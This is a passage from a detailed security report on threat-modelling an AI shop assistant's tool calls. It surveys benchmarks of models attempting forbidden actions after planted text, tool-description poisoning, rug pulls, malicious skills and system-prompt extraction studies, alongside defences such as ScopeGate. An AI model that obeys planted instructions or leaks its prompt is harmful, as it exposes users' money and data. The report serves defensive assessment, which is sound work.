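- **LangChain and LangGraph**, general frameworks for building agents that the audit counts as one, look up the tool by the name in the model's output, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but that code has no guaranteed power to stop it. They can also add human approval.
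- **LlamaIndex**, another general framework, checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. If the name is wrong, the model receives an error message, but the framework doesn't treat it as a security event.
- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit** connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Developers can limit which actions it offers and which operations its key permits. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for the amount, customer and payment.

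All three have capability gating. The Stripe result matters most to a business like the shop because the toolkit moves money, but the audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit with the same result as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research, but the citation doesn't independently confirm the result.

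### How often models attempt the forbidden call

How much the missing check matters depends on how often models produce unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic therefore draws on a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which planted text presents a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, suited to high-volume work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189.

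These figures count attempts rather than breaches, because the test environment blocked the real action every time. A check in a real application might have blocked it too. The models behind the averages also differed widely. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the forbidden action and GLM-5.2 did so 8.7% of the time, while two of the cheaper models attempted it every time. One of those two, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024. The averages come without confidence intervals. "Suited to high-volume work" is a judgement about price, so the figures don't show which models companies use.

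How the attack was presented made a large difference. In separate paired tests, GLM-4.7 attempted the action 28% of the time when the planted text asked for it crudely and 100% when the text made it part of the task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 3% to 46%. A tester who tried only crude attacks on the shop assistant could wrongly conclude that it is safe. These tests used one author's scenarios and lasted a single turn, so the size of the effect may not carry over to longer conversations.

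### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control, ScopeGate, that sits between the model and the tools. Applied to a refund in the shop, its five stages would work like this:

1. **Scope.** Does the policy mention the refund tool? If not, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. **Authorization.** Is the destination on the list of allowed accounts?
3. **Money ceiling.** Is the amount a real, finite number between zero and the limit?
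4. **Idempotency.** Does the call come with a trusted identifier that lets the payment system recognise a repeat?
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage, and refuses if an error occurs along the way.

To show the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting a change of a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code applied the change in a mock payment system. ScopeGate rejected the same call at the authorization stage, and nothing changed.

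ScopeGate then blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An attacker model that could read the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorized attempts over 40 turns, and none succeeded. Of the other 11 turns, nine produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

An earlier version of ScopeGate refused a refund only if the amount was greater than the limit. This let through "not a number", a special value that makes every greater-than comparison false in most programming languages. The test suite exposed the flaw, and ScopeGate now requires proof that the amount is in range.

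The same person wrote the control and the prepared attacks, and may have overlooked the same kinds of attack in both. The test also has only ten legitimate calls, so a control that wrongly refused 10% of legitimate calls would still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of allowing all ten. At the shop, such refusals would keep customers from getting their money.

ScopeGate doesn't detect injection or control what the assistant writes to a customer. As published, it sets one ceiling per tool and keeps no running total. To cap refunds at the price of an order, the shop would have to use its order records to load a separate policy for each conversation.

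Researchers disagree about who may write that policy. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any contribution from a model, even before the application runs, arguing that an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the policy. *ToolFence* (2026) lets an isolated model write the policy from only the user's request and the tool definitions. This policy can require a value to come from a particular field in an earlier tool's output, and limits the number of calls. Generating the policy this way saves a lot of work in an application with hundreds of tools. But, like CaMeL, ToolFence doesn't protect the shop from its own users. The shop has three tools and a written refund policy, so its developers can reasonably write the rules themselves.

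### The code around the model

Per-call authorization is code, so it can have bugs, like the rest of the software that assembles prompts and runs tools. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies that software in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, open files, control a browser and use saved passwords, all with the permissions of the person who started it.

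The researchers drew a data flow diagram, applied STRIDE and identified five boundaries that should have a check. They left out repudiation and most denial of service, which are hard to find by reading code. The last column below adds the nearest equivalent in the shop.

| Boundary | What the check should establish | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Text into the prompt or memory | The text is safe to place among trusted instructions | Attachment text |
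| Values into something that executes them | The value is safe to run or load | Arguments in a tool request |
| Actions on files and other resources | The action stays within its permitted area and size | The code that opens attachments |
| Data going out | The address, log entry or error message is safe to send | Email and monitoring logs |
| Callers into functions | The caller may use this function | Account lookup |

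Researchers collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, along with the code from before each fix. Maintainers and reviewers had rated 12 of the flaws critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. Authorization bypass, in which someone gets past a check on what they are allowed to do, was the largest class, with 77 advisories.

The team then tested two common code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 advisories it had set aside while writing its own rules. With their standard rules, Semgrep found 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. With rules written for agents, the figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%. The whole collection included 15 flaws in which a program follows a disguised link to a file it shouldn't touch. Semgrep found none of these with its standard rules and 13 with the agent rules. An assessor who runs only a scanner with its standard rules on an agent's code should expect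 to miss most flaws of the kinds in this collection.

The higher figures probably overstate how many flaws the scanners found, because the researchers counted a flaw as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even an unrelated line. On the current version of OpenClaw, the improved scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only 3 in each sample matched the kind of flaw the rule was meant to find, a precision of 12%. At five minutes per warning, reading the shorter list would take about 290 hours.

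Scanners did worst when correctness depended on a rule that the code doesn't state, such as who owns a record. The shop's account lookup has this kind of fault. Its code takes an account number and returns the record, as a lookup should, so only someone who knows that customers may see only their own records would notice the missing check. The assessors should look for this fault by hand, starting from the system map.

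Zhang and colleagues expect their boundaries to apply to other agents on personal computers, but they haven't tested this. The boundaries are even less certain to apply to a cloud application like the shop assistant. The 446 advisories also come from one heavily studied project, so they don't show how many flaws an ordinary agent has.

### Why a stolen token needs no prompt injection

So far the attacker has had to work through the model, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains why a thief with a stolen token can bypass it. OAuth access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who has a copy. The service can't distinguish a thief's request from the agent's if the token permits both. A thief with the shop's service credential could go straight to the account system, without opening a ticket or planting an instruction.

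This also means some controls protect against a manipulated model but not against a thief. Let *C* be everything the assistant's credentials permit. The tools can't do more than that, so *R* ⊆ *C*. A destination check in the assistant's own software makes *R* smaller but doesn't change *C*, so a thief who bypasses that software gets all of *C*. To protect against both, the account and payment systems must make the checks themselves, or the credential must permit less.

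### Salesloft Drift

Drift is Salesloft's chat agent for company websites. Customers could connect it to other services, including Salesforce, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which relays findings from the security firm Mandiant, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment, took the customers' tokens and used them to read data.

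The thefts from Salesforce ran from August 8 to at least August 18, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. The intruder also used tokens for another Drift connection to access a very small number of Google email accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20. None of the reports describes a prompt injection.

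The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its losses. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and it kept its support cases in Salesforce. The intruder logged in with the stolen credential on August 12, spent several days learning how the data was organized, and exported the text of the support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the problem on August 23.

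The cases contained whatever customers had typed, including 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) notes that companies often kept passwords and keys in Salesforce records, so an attacker with one stolen token could also get into other systems. The shop's assessors should therefore search a sample of its tickets for such secrets.

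SpecterOps also points out that Drift's customers had in effect extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without realizing it. A map that showed Drift only as an approved application inside Salesforce would have left out that cloud, where the tokens were stored.

The theft also complicates the advice to replace one broad credential with many narrow ones. Drift's tokens belonged to separate companies but were kept in one place, and hundreds of organizations lost data. If the shop stored the tokens of all logged-in customers on one server, an intruder could take every token that was still valid, exposing fewer than 40,000 accounts but more than one. Short lifetimes would help by leaving fewer tokens valid at any moment.

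The credential inventory should also record who can revoke each credential. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens itself by changing keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a software package that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys, and environment variables, the settings in which many applications keep their secrets. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

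The attackers seem to have got in through a security scanner called Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without pinning its version. As LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer understand it, a compromised copy of Trivy read the long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. Every step of the build had access to those credentials, although the scanner did not need them. LiteLLM has since begun moving to short-lived publishing credentials and separate environments for each step.

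The sources disagree on how long the poisoned versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration fits the download count better, because LiteLLM's normal rate, which PyPI puts at about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions, would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes. Neither total is a count of victims, because automated systems may install a package many times and some machines have no secrets worth stealing.

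Hartman attributes the attack's success to LiteLLM's role as a store of keys for many AI services. That role makes LiteLLM an attractive target, but the company attributes the attack to the build process, and customers who ran its official packaged gateway were unaffected because the gateway used pinned versions. In the shop's case, any package in the assistant's software could read the service credential if it is in an environment variable. The assessors should therefore list the packages that run beside each credential and check that developers have pinned their versions.

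### From defaults to the shop's own code

The framework audit describes the frameworks' defaults, so it can't show how many deployed applications lack a per-call check. A developer may have written one in the tool itself or in the payment system behind it. The shop's refund code, for example, might compare account numbers even if its framework never does. A developer can also switch off a default check or set it to allow every account. Researchers would need to examine a sample of running applications to estimate how common the weakness is. The three products may also have changed since the audit.

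The shop's assessors can settle the question for one application with the method Mellafe Zuvic used on LangChain. In a test copy of the system, they replace the model with a short script that always produces the tool call they want. The script requests a $500 refund to a stranger's account, then the same legitimate refund twice, then another customer's record. The assessors see whether each call goes through. The result doesn't depend on which model the shop uses, and they don't have to write any prompt injections. They can repeat the test whenever a developer adds a tool.

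The same test helps with errors that involve no attacker. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven models tested called more tools for private data than the request required, with about 0.7 extra calls per request on average.

To test what a thief could do with the service credential, the assessors copy it from the test system to another computer and use it to request an account record directly. The script can't test this because its calls still pass through the shop's software. If the direct request returns the record, anyone who steals the credential can bypass every check in the assistant's software.

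## Agents that choose tools and data sources at run time

Assessors can script every kind of call the shop assistant might make, because it has only three tools and the shop wrote all of them. Suppose the shop then connects the assistant to a delivery-tracking company's MCP server so that customers can ask where their parcels are. The assistant gets its tracking tools from that server while it is running. If the company later adds a tool or rewords a description, the assessors' diagram will be out of date even though the shop hasn't changed any code.

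The diagram would still show data passing between the shop and the server, but not which tools the server offered or how they might combine with the shop's own. With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs in which one tool's output could become another's input. The shop's three tools make 6 pairs. If the tracking server offers five more, there are 8 × 7 = 56 pairs.

### How an agent discovers tools

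When the assistant's software requests the tool list, the server's reply includes a freshness time, which is how long the software may reuse the list before requesting it again. The July revision of the specification made this field required, and the specification's example sets it to five minutes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A server can also announce that its list has changed. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) limits these notices to applications that have asked for them, and the specification only recommends that servers send them. Applications may also ignore them. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, users report that the code editor didn't act on such notices during a session, so new tools stayed hidden until a restart. The absence of a notice therefore doesn't show testers that the list is unchanged.

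The tool list may also depend on the caller's credential, because Model Context Protocol lets a server return only the tools that the credential permits. A tester with a restricted account could therefore see fewer tools than the live assistant does. Under the July revision, the list may no longer differ between connections or change as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection, but servers that follow older versions may still behave that way.

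### Tool descriptions as instructions

A tool's description states what the tool does and when the model should use it. The tracking company would write this text, and the shop's software would put it in the context window with the refund policy. Unlike an attachment, which reaches the model only when the assistant reads the ticket it is attached to, the description is present in every conversation in which the tool is available, even if nobody mentions a parcel and the model never calls the tool.

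*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool's description directed an agent to read configuration files and login keys and pass them along in a harmless-looking argument. The tool didn't need access to the files because the agent already had access. In a variant called shadowing, one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. For example, the tracking company's description could influence whom the assistant emails.

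In a rug pull, a server gives a tool a harmless description, then changes it after someone approves the tool. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a fast version, in which the server alters a tool's parameters between listing the tool and receiving the call. It also describes a server that gives its tool the same name as a trusted tool, so that calls go to the wrong server. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool name, but warns against using the name a server gives itself, because another server could have the same name.

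### Tool search, skills and other agents

An agent with hundreds of tools may not load every tool's description. Tool search gives the model only the tools in a catalogue whose descriptions match the task, so the list can differ between requests. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can copy a description. If *k* impostors have the same description as the real tool, a search based on descriptions finds the real one with probability 1/(*k* + 1), or 11% with eight impostors. An attacker can also write a description that matches the task better than the real tool's, a risk that *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) calls tool selection manipulation.

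A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. Installing one can add to both halves of the reachability rule, because the skill's author can now write to the model and the scripts may give the model new powers. Some marketplaces send the agent to a GitHub repository for the skills they list instead of storing them. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 listed skills that led to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have taken over. The attacker could then have changed the contents of a skill that someone had already approved.

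Calls to other agents are even less transparent. According to *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), an agent that hands over part of a task typically passes on the whole conversation. The second agent may also have tools of its own. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) treats plugins, skills, protocol servers and sub-agents as a single supply-chain threat, because any of them can give an agent abilities that its user didn't expect. Assessors can put all four through the same approval process.

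### What scans of MCP servers found

In *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla, an independent researcher, searched eleven sources in July 2026 for MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla confirmed 640, ran automated security tests on 414 of them, and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers after checking the strongest findings by hand. Across the 640 servers, 687 tools appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run operating system commands without requiring a credential. A few servers with many such tools could account for much of that total.

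The study's most prominent finding is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them used API keys or fixed tokens. Only one search counted the servers that required no credential at all, which were 106 of 464, or 23%. The 91.8% figure probably overstates the share of servers without OAuth, because the tests left out servers that rejected the first probes, and those likely have better access control.

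The automated tests flagged 38 servers (9%) for command injection and 47 (11%) for tool poisoning, but Padilla hasn't measured how often the flags are correct. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study of other scanners, called MCPZoo, in which people checked a sample of alerts and confirmed fewer than half. Searches for known flaws also need checking. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and kept only 24, partly because "MCP" has other meanings. Most of the 24 were of high or critical severity.

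Three days after one of Padilla's searches, 41.6% of the servers it had found were gone. Listings in the official registry are steadier. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of that registry over 89 days, covering 19,099 servers. Within a month, 11.9% of entries changed, and only 3.3% of descriptions changed in that time. The median daily rate of change, 1.465%, would suggest that 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36% of entries change within a month, but the measured share was lower because the same few servers kept changing. The descriptions were the registry's short summaries, and Bharti didn't observe the tool descriptions that models read.

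A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same. Chen and colleagues sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses even though the researchers had fixed the software versions. A version number therefore may not identify a tool's behaviour, though these changes aren't evidence of an attack.

### What scans of skills found

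Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and compared the verdicts of several scanners. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) ran its own detector on skills from three marketplaces. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) scanned all the skills on the ClawHub marketplace and the 100 most used on Skills.sh, another marketplace.

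| Study | Skills | Result | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 collected; each scanner covered only some | Scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% | Two researchers judged 18 repositories, all benign |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 131 confirmed as malicious | Reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and couldn't settle 121 |
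| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | All of ClawHub, plus 100 from Skills.sh | 76 confirmed as malicious, counting copies separately | Researchers reviewed only some of the flagged skills |

The range in the first row depends as much on the scanner as on the skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

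Holzbauer's team then took a sample of skills that two scanners had flagged and compared each with the project around it. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Because the sample included only flagged skills, this figure doesn't estimate the share of all skills that are malicious. The sample also excluded ClawHub, where the 76 malicious skills were found. The figure depends on an automated judgement that an attacker could fool with a plausible project. The human check found all 18 cases benign, but a check that small is compatible with a true malicious share of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

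The detector in the second row has a reported precision of 0.83, based on 131 true positives and 27 clear false alarms. This calculation leaves out 121 disputed cases and 80 security-testing tools. If all the disputed cases were false alarms, precision would fall to 131/279, or 0.47. An assessor can reasonably use a scanner to choose which skills to read first, but its results are a poor basis for admitting or rejecting a skill.

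### What public listings leave out

Many organizations run MCP servers on employees' computers or behind a login, where an internet scan can't reach them. Padilla thinks local servers may be the majority. Other samples also have gaps. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) covers 1,360 servers, all easy-to-run packages. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 skill listings but deliberately omitted the most popular skills and the unused ones. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. It had dropped 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, some possibly because they were malicious.

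Even a complete scan of listings would not measure the risk across the servers that organizations use. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if server *i* is vulnerable and 0 if not, and let *u*ᵢ be the number of organizations that use it. A scan of *N* listings measures Σ*v*ᵢ / *N*, while the risk across servers in use is Σ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ*u*ᵢ. The two can differ widely if a few servers have most of the users, and none of these studies measured use by organizations. The scans give the shop a reason to examine the tracking company's server, but the shop can't use them to estimate the chance that that server is unsafe.

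### How to model an open system

If assessors can't list every tool, they can describe classes of tools and state what must be true of every tool in each class. Four classes are enough for the shop, and a tool can belong to more than one.

| Class | Shop example | What must hold for every tool in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | Account lookup | It returns only the logged-in customer's data |
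| Changes something or spends money | Refund | Code outside the model checks the actual values in each call |
| Sends data outside | Email, delivery tracking | Code outside the model fixes the recipient and the permitted fields |
| Brings in outside text | Delivery tracking, ticket reading | The text can't relax the checks on any later call |

Assessors can now examine combinations of classes, and a new tool needs a fresh analysis only if it fits none of the existing classes. For tools that change something, SC Media's *After the identity fix* suggests that the agent may prepare a high-impact action, but a separate step must confirm it before it takes effect.

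MCP helps with the sorting by letting a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside parties. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and open to the outside (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A hostile server can supply false labels, and even an accurate label can mislead. The tracking tool could correctly be labeled read-only, because looking up a parcel changes nothing, yet each lookup sends data to another company. Risk is a property of the whole session, because it depends on which other tools the agent has (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

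Assessors draw the admission step as a separate process on the diagram. They record who can add a tool server, what that person sees, what the software stores after approval, and whether the model can also add servers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* considers an attacker who plants text to steer the model towards a server the attacker has chosen, and proposes a cryptographic check that would keep the model from using any server the operator hasn't approved. Reviewers should see all the text the model will see, including anything an approval window might hide.

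An assessment should always assume that one server is hostile. That server can read every argument it receives, and it can write to the model through its descriptions and results. The blast radius then depends on what the other tools would do at its request. The assumption is useful even when the supplier is honest, because an intruder in the supplier's systems would have the same powers.

Test results should refer to specific **versions** of the software. The shop can pin the version of software it runs itself. For a remote server, it can only record the date, the credential, the model, and a hash of each tool's definition, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The shop's software can compare hashes whenever it fetches the list of tools and refuse a changed tool until someone approves it.

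A hash of the definition won't reveal a change in behaviour, so Chen and colleagues also record a tool's answers to test inputs and later repeat a secret selection of them. If a changed tool answers a share *γ* of inputs differently, the probability that *m* random tests with exact comparison all miss the change is (1 − *γ*)ᵐ. With *γ* = 5% and 64 tests, that is about 4%. In their trial with an agent, these checks reduced the number of tasks contaminated by a swapped tool from 15 to 9 out of 16. The checks can't detect a server that answers correctly while copying the data it receives. The status of a parcel in transit also changes, so the shop would have to test with old deliveries whose status should stay the same.

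### Learning permitted behaviour from recordings

Writing conditions for every class takes work, and developers may not know everything an agent does. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) instead derives the limits from recorded runs. The system records the sequence of tool calls and where each argument came from. In the shop's recordings, a refund's destination would normally come from the order, so a destination from an attachment would stand out.

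A classifier trained on the recordings estimates the probability that a call is malicious. The system allows calls that score below 0.33 and blocks those that score 0.66 or above. For calls in between, it checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against earlier legitimate runs and their sources. If that check is inconclusive, a language model assesses whether the call fits the user's request.

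Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs with seven agents, where it allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. The test runs were held out from training but resembled the training runs. On unseen tasks from two existing benchmarks, the system still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. The paper's abstract gives 95.1% and 94.3% for the same benchmarks, but those figures come from a rule-based version fitted to the runs it was tested on. On held-out runs, that version allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

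The drop to 64.4% supports the main objection to this approach, that recordings miss rare but legitimate behaviour. Part of the drop, though, occurs because the benchmark tasks often leave details such as the payee to an untrusted file. At the shop, a refund split between two cards might happen twice a year and never appear in the recordings. Sequeira and colleagues answer that unfamiliar calls go to the language model judge and that developers can update the system with new runs. But their rule-based version allows any call that matches none of its rules, so an unfamiliar attack could pass without reaching the judge.

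The paper also acknowledges that an attack can imitate normal behaviour and that the system relies partly on the agent's own report of where each value came from. Like CaMeL and ToolFence, the system assumes honest users.

Recordings are still useful for checking a threat model. If they contain a sequence of calls that isn't on the map, the assessors have missed it. But a sequence that doesn't appear in them may still be possible, and a newly connected server has no recordings.

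### The delivery-tracking server

The shop's assessors can now work through the new connection, assuming that the server is hostile.

| New flow | What the server could do | What the shop requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description into the context window | Influence every conversation | The shop writes its own description and ignores the server's |
| Tracking request to the server | Collect whatever the model includes | The shop's software supplies the tracking number from the customer's order, and nothing else |
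| Tracking result into the context window | Plant instructions | The software accepts only a date and one of a few fixed statuses |
| Refund or email after the result | Make the assistant misuse its other tools | The checks outside the model apply as before |

The second row matters even if the company is honest. Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks involving personal information, and 81% to 88% of the tool calls included private details that the tool didn't need. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this to between 36% and 76%. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may be more careful, but the shop doesn't have to depend on this if the model doesn't fill in any arguments.

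These requirements make the open list fixed again. The shop has a single tracking tool with a known description, and a new tool on the company's server won't reach the assistant until a developer adds it. This restriction matters little for an application that needs one function. A general-purpose assistant that finds tools by searching would lose much of its value under it, so its assessors have to rely on the classes.

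One threat remains even when all four requirements are met, because the server can still return a false parcel status. If it reports a delivered kettle as lost, the assistant may issue a refund that the shop's policy allows, even without a planted instruction. The running total limits the loss to the price of each order, but the server could return the same false status to every customer who asks. If 200 customers a day asked about $40 orders, the shop could lose $8,000 a day. The shop could cap the daily total of lost-parcel refunds or have staff confirm them with the courier.

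To test this, the assessors connect a test copy of the assistant to a server they control. The server changes its description after approval, returns text with planted instructions, and reports every parcel as lost. The assessors watch how the assistant responds, without touching the tracking company's systems.

### When to reopen the threat model

A reworded description or a new version of an approved tool should send that tool back through admission. The team should reopen the threat model itself when a change could make its classes or assumptions wrong:

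- The agent gains a tool that fits no existing class, or a combination of classes that nobody has analysed.
- The agent gains tool search, installable skills, stored memory or the ability to call other agents.
- A new group of people can write something that reaches the model.
- A credential gains broader permissions, or a server starts to use a different one.
- A supplier changes hands, or a package moves to a new repository.
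- The application owner switches models or removes a check outside the model.
- A new protocol version changes how the agent discovers tools, as the July revision of MCP did.
- An incident, a test or a recording reveals behaviour that the model said couldn't happen.

Bharti's figures give a rough idea of how often the smaller admission checks would be needed. If an organization used ten servers picked at random from the registry, and each had an independent 11.9% chance of a changed entry within 30 days, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. Bharti also tested whether reviewers could save time by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about a fifth of the description changes among servers already on record, so Bharti recommends checking whenever a hash changes and periodically reviewing the whole list.

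## Black-box, grey-box and white-box access: what experiments show

Many checks in a threat model need material that an outsider wouldn't have. Testers can't replace the model with a script without the code that runs the tools, or see whether attachment text entered the context window without the logs. Before testing begins, the shop has to decide how much of this material to give them. The options are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

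### What testers receive

| Level | What the shop's testers receive | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A customer account, with the chat window and the ticket form | Everything between the question and the answer |
| Grey-box | Also the system prompt, the tool definitions, several test accounts, and logs of the model's inputs and tool calls | The code that assembles the context window and runs the tools |
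| White-box | Also the source code, the configuration and the credential settings | Whatever the model provider keeps to itself |

Firms may draw these lines in different places, so the agreement should list the items themselves.

Researchers who study models use these terms differently. In the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a white-box attacker has the model's weights, architecture and training information, and a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. By that definition, the shop's testers have only black-box access to the model even if they have read every line of the shop's code, because the provider keeps the weights. The shop could hand over weights only if it ran an open model itself. A test report should therefore state the access level for both the application and the model, here "white-box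 application, black-box model".

### The tester's knowledge and the attacker's

Testers can use the source code without assuming that attackers have it. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that applies this distinction, using two AI agents. One reads the source code and records possible routes from outside input to a sensitive operation. The other tries those routes on a running copy of the software. It may also read the code, but it has to attack through an interface that a real attacker would have, such as file upload. A separate program checks whether the attack worked.

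A report that confuses what the testers know with what an attacker might know can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose testers with only the chat window try for three days to get an improper refund and fail. If they report that an outside attacker can't get one, they are claiming more than their test showed, because a former employee may know exactly which arguments the refund tool accepts, and a fraudster may have months to try.

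A tester with full access might call the refund function from inside the shop's network and send $500 to a stranger. This would show that a check is missing, but not that any customer can steal $500, because a customer would first have to get the model to make that call. For each finding, the report should state what the testers knew, what an attacker would need to know or possess, and how the attacker could get it.

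Security engineers usually assume a well-informed attacker. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) applies this to agents by assuming that the attacker knows the prompt templates and the tool definitions. It treats access to the model's weights and knowledge of the user's task as separate matters. For example, an attacker might know every argument of the shop's email tool without knowing what the next customer will ask.

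### Whether a system prompt stays secret

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can learn what a system prompt contains, because models often reveal it. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models and instructed each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to persuade each model to disclose the code. It succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. Of the other 67, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so none has been shown to resist.

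A model counted as leaking after a single disclosure, so the figure doesn't show how reliably a model leaks. The catalogue also includes many cheap and niche models that a shop might never rent. Still, *Just Ask* (2026), which extracted prompts from deployed models, concludes that nobody can keep a prompt secret with current technology.

Extracting a whole prompt from a complex agent is harder. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing extraction method on 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The method recovered less from longer, more structured prompts, and even less when only the final answer was visible. The paper also introduced a method that did better. The shop assistant's prompt would fall within that range of lengths, and its customers see only the final answer, so an attacker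 might get a rough copy rather than an exact one.

### What the prompt and tool list are worth to an attacker

An attacker may need only a rough copy of an agent to attack it. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five commercial coding agents from their leaked prompts and attacked them through the description of a malicious tool. The attack had to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user had asked for. For each agent, the researchers combined 10 commands with 10 user requests and varied how much the attacker knew.

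| What the attacker knew | Average success |
|---|---|
| The agent's full prompt and tool definitions | 70% |
| Related prompts found online, not identical to the agent's | 71% |
| Neither | 20% |

Results for individual agents varied widely around the averages. Without any prompt to read, the attack still worked 61% of the time on one agent and never on another. Xie and colleagues had also designed their method around reading the prompt, so the 20% figure measures that method without its main input. An attacker who designed a method to work without the prompt might do better.

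Other experiments found smaller effects. *ToolTweak* (2025) attacks how an agent chooses between tools. Its success rate rose from about 73% when the attacker saw one tool to 81.6% when the attacker saw them all. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether it helps an attacker to know more trivial details, the names of the user and the model. Knowing both added 4.1% to the success rate, and wrong guesses slightly reduced it.

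The value of inside knowledge depends on the attack, so the shop can't use a single percentage to estimate how much a black-box test would miss. The coding agent result is a reason for the shop to give testers the system prompt. If attackers can do as well with a similar prompt from the internet, withholding the real one mainly handicaps the testers.

### What logs are worth to a tester

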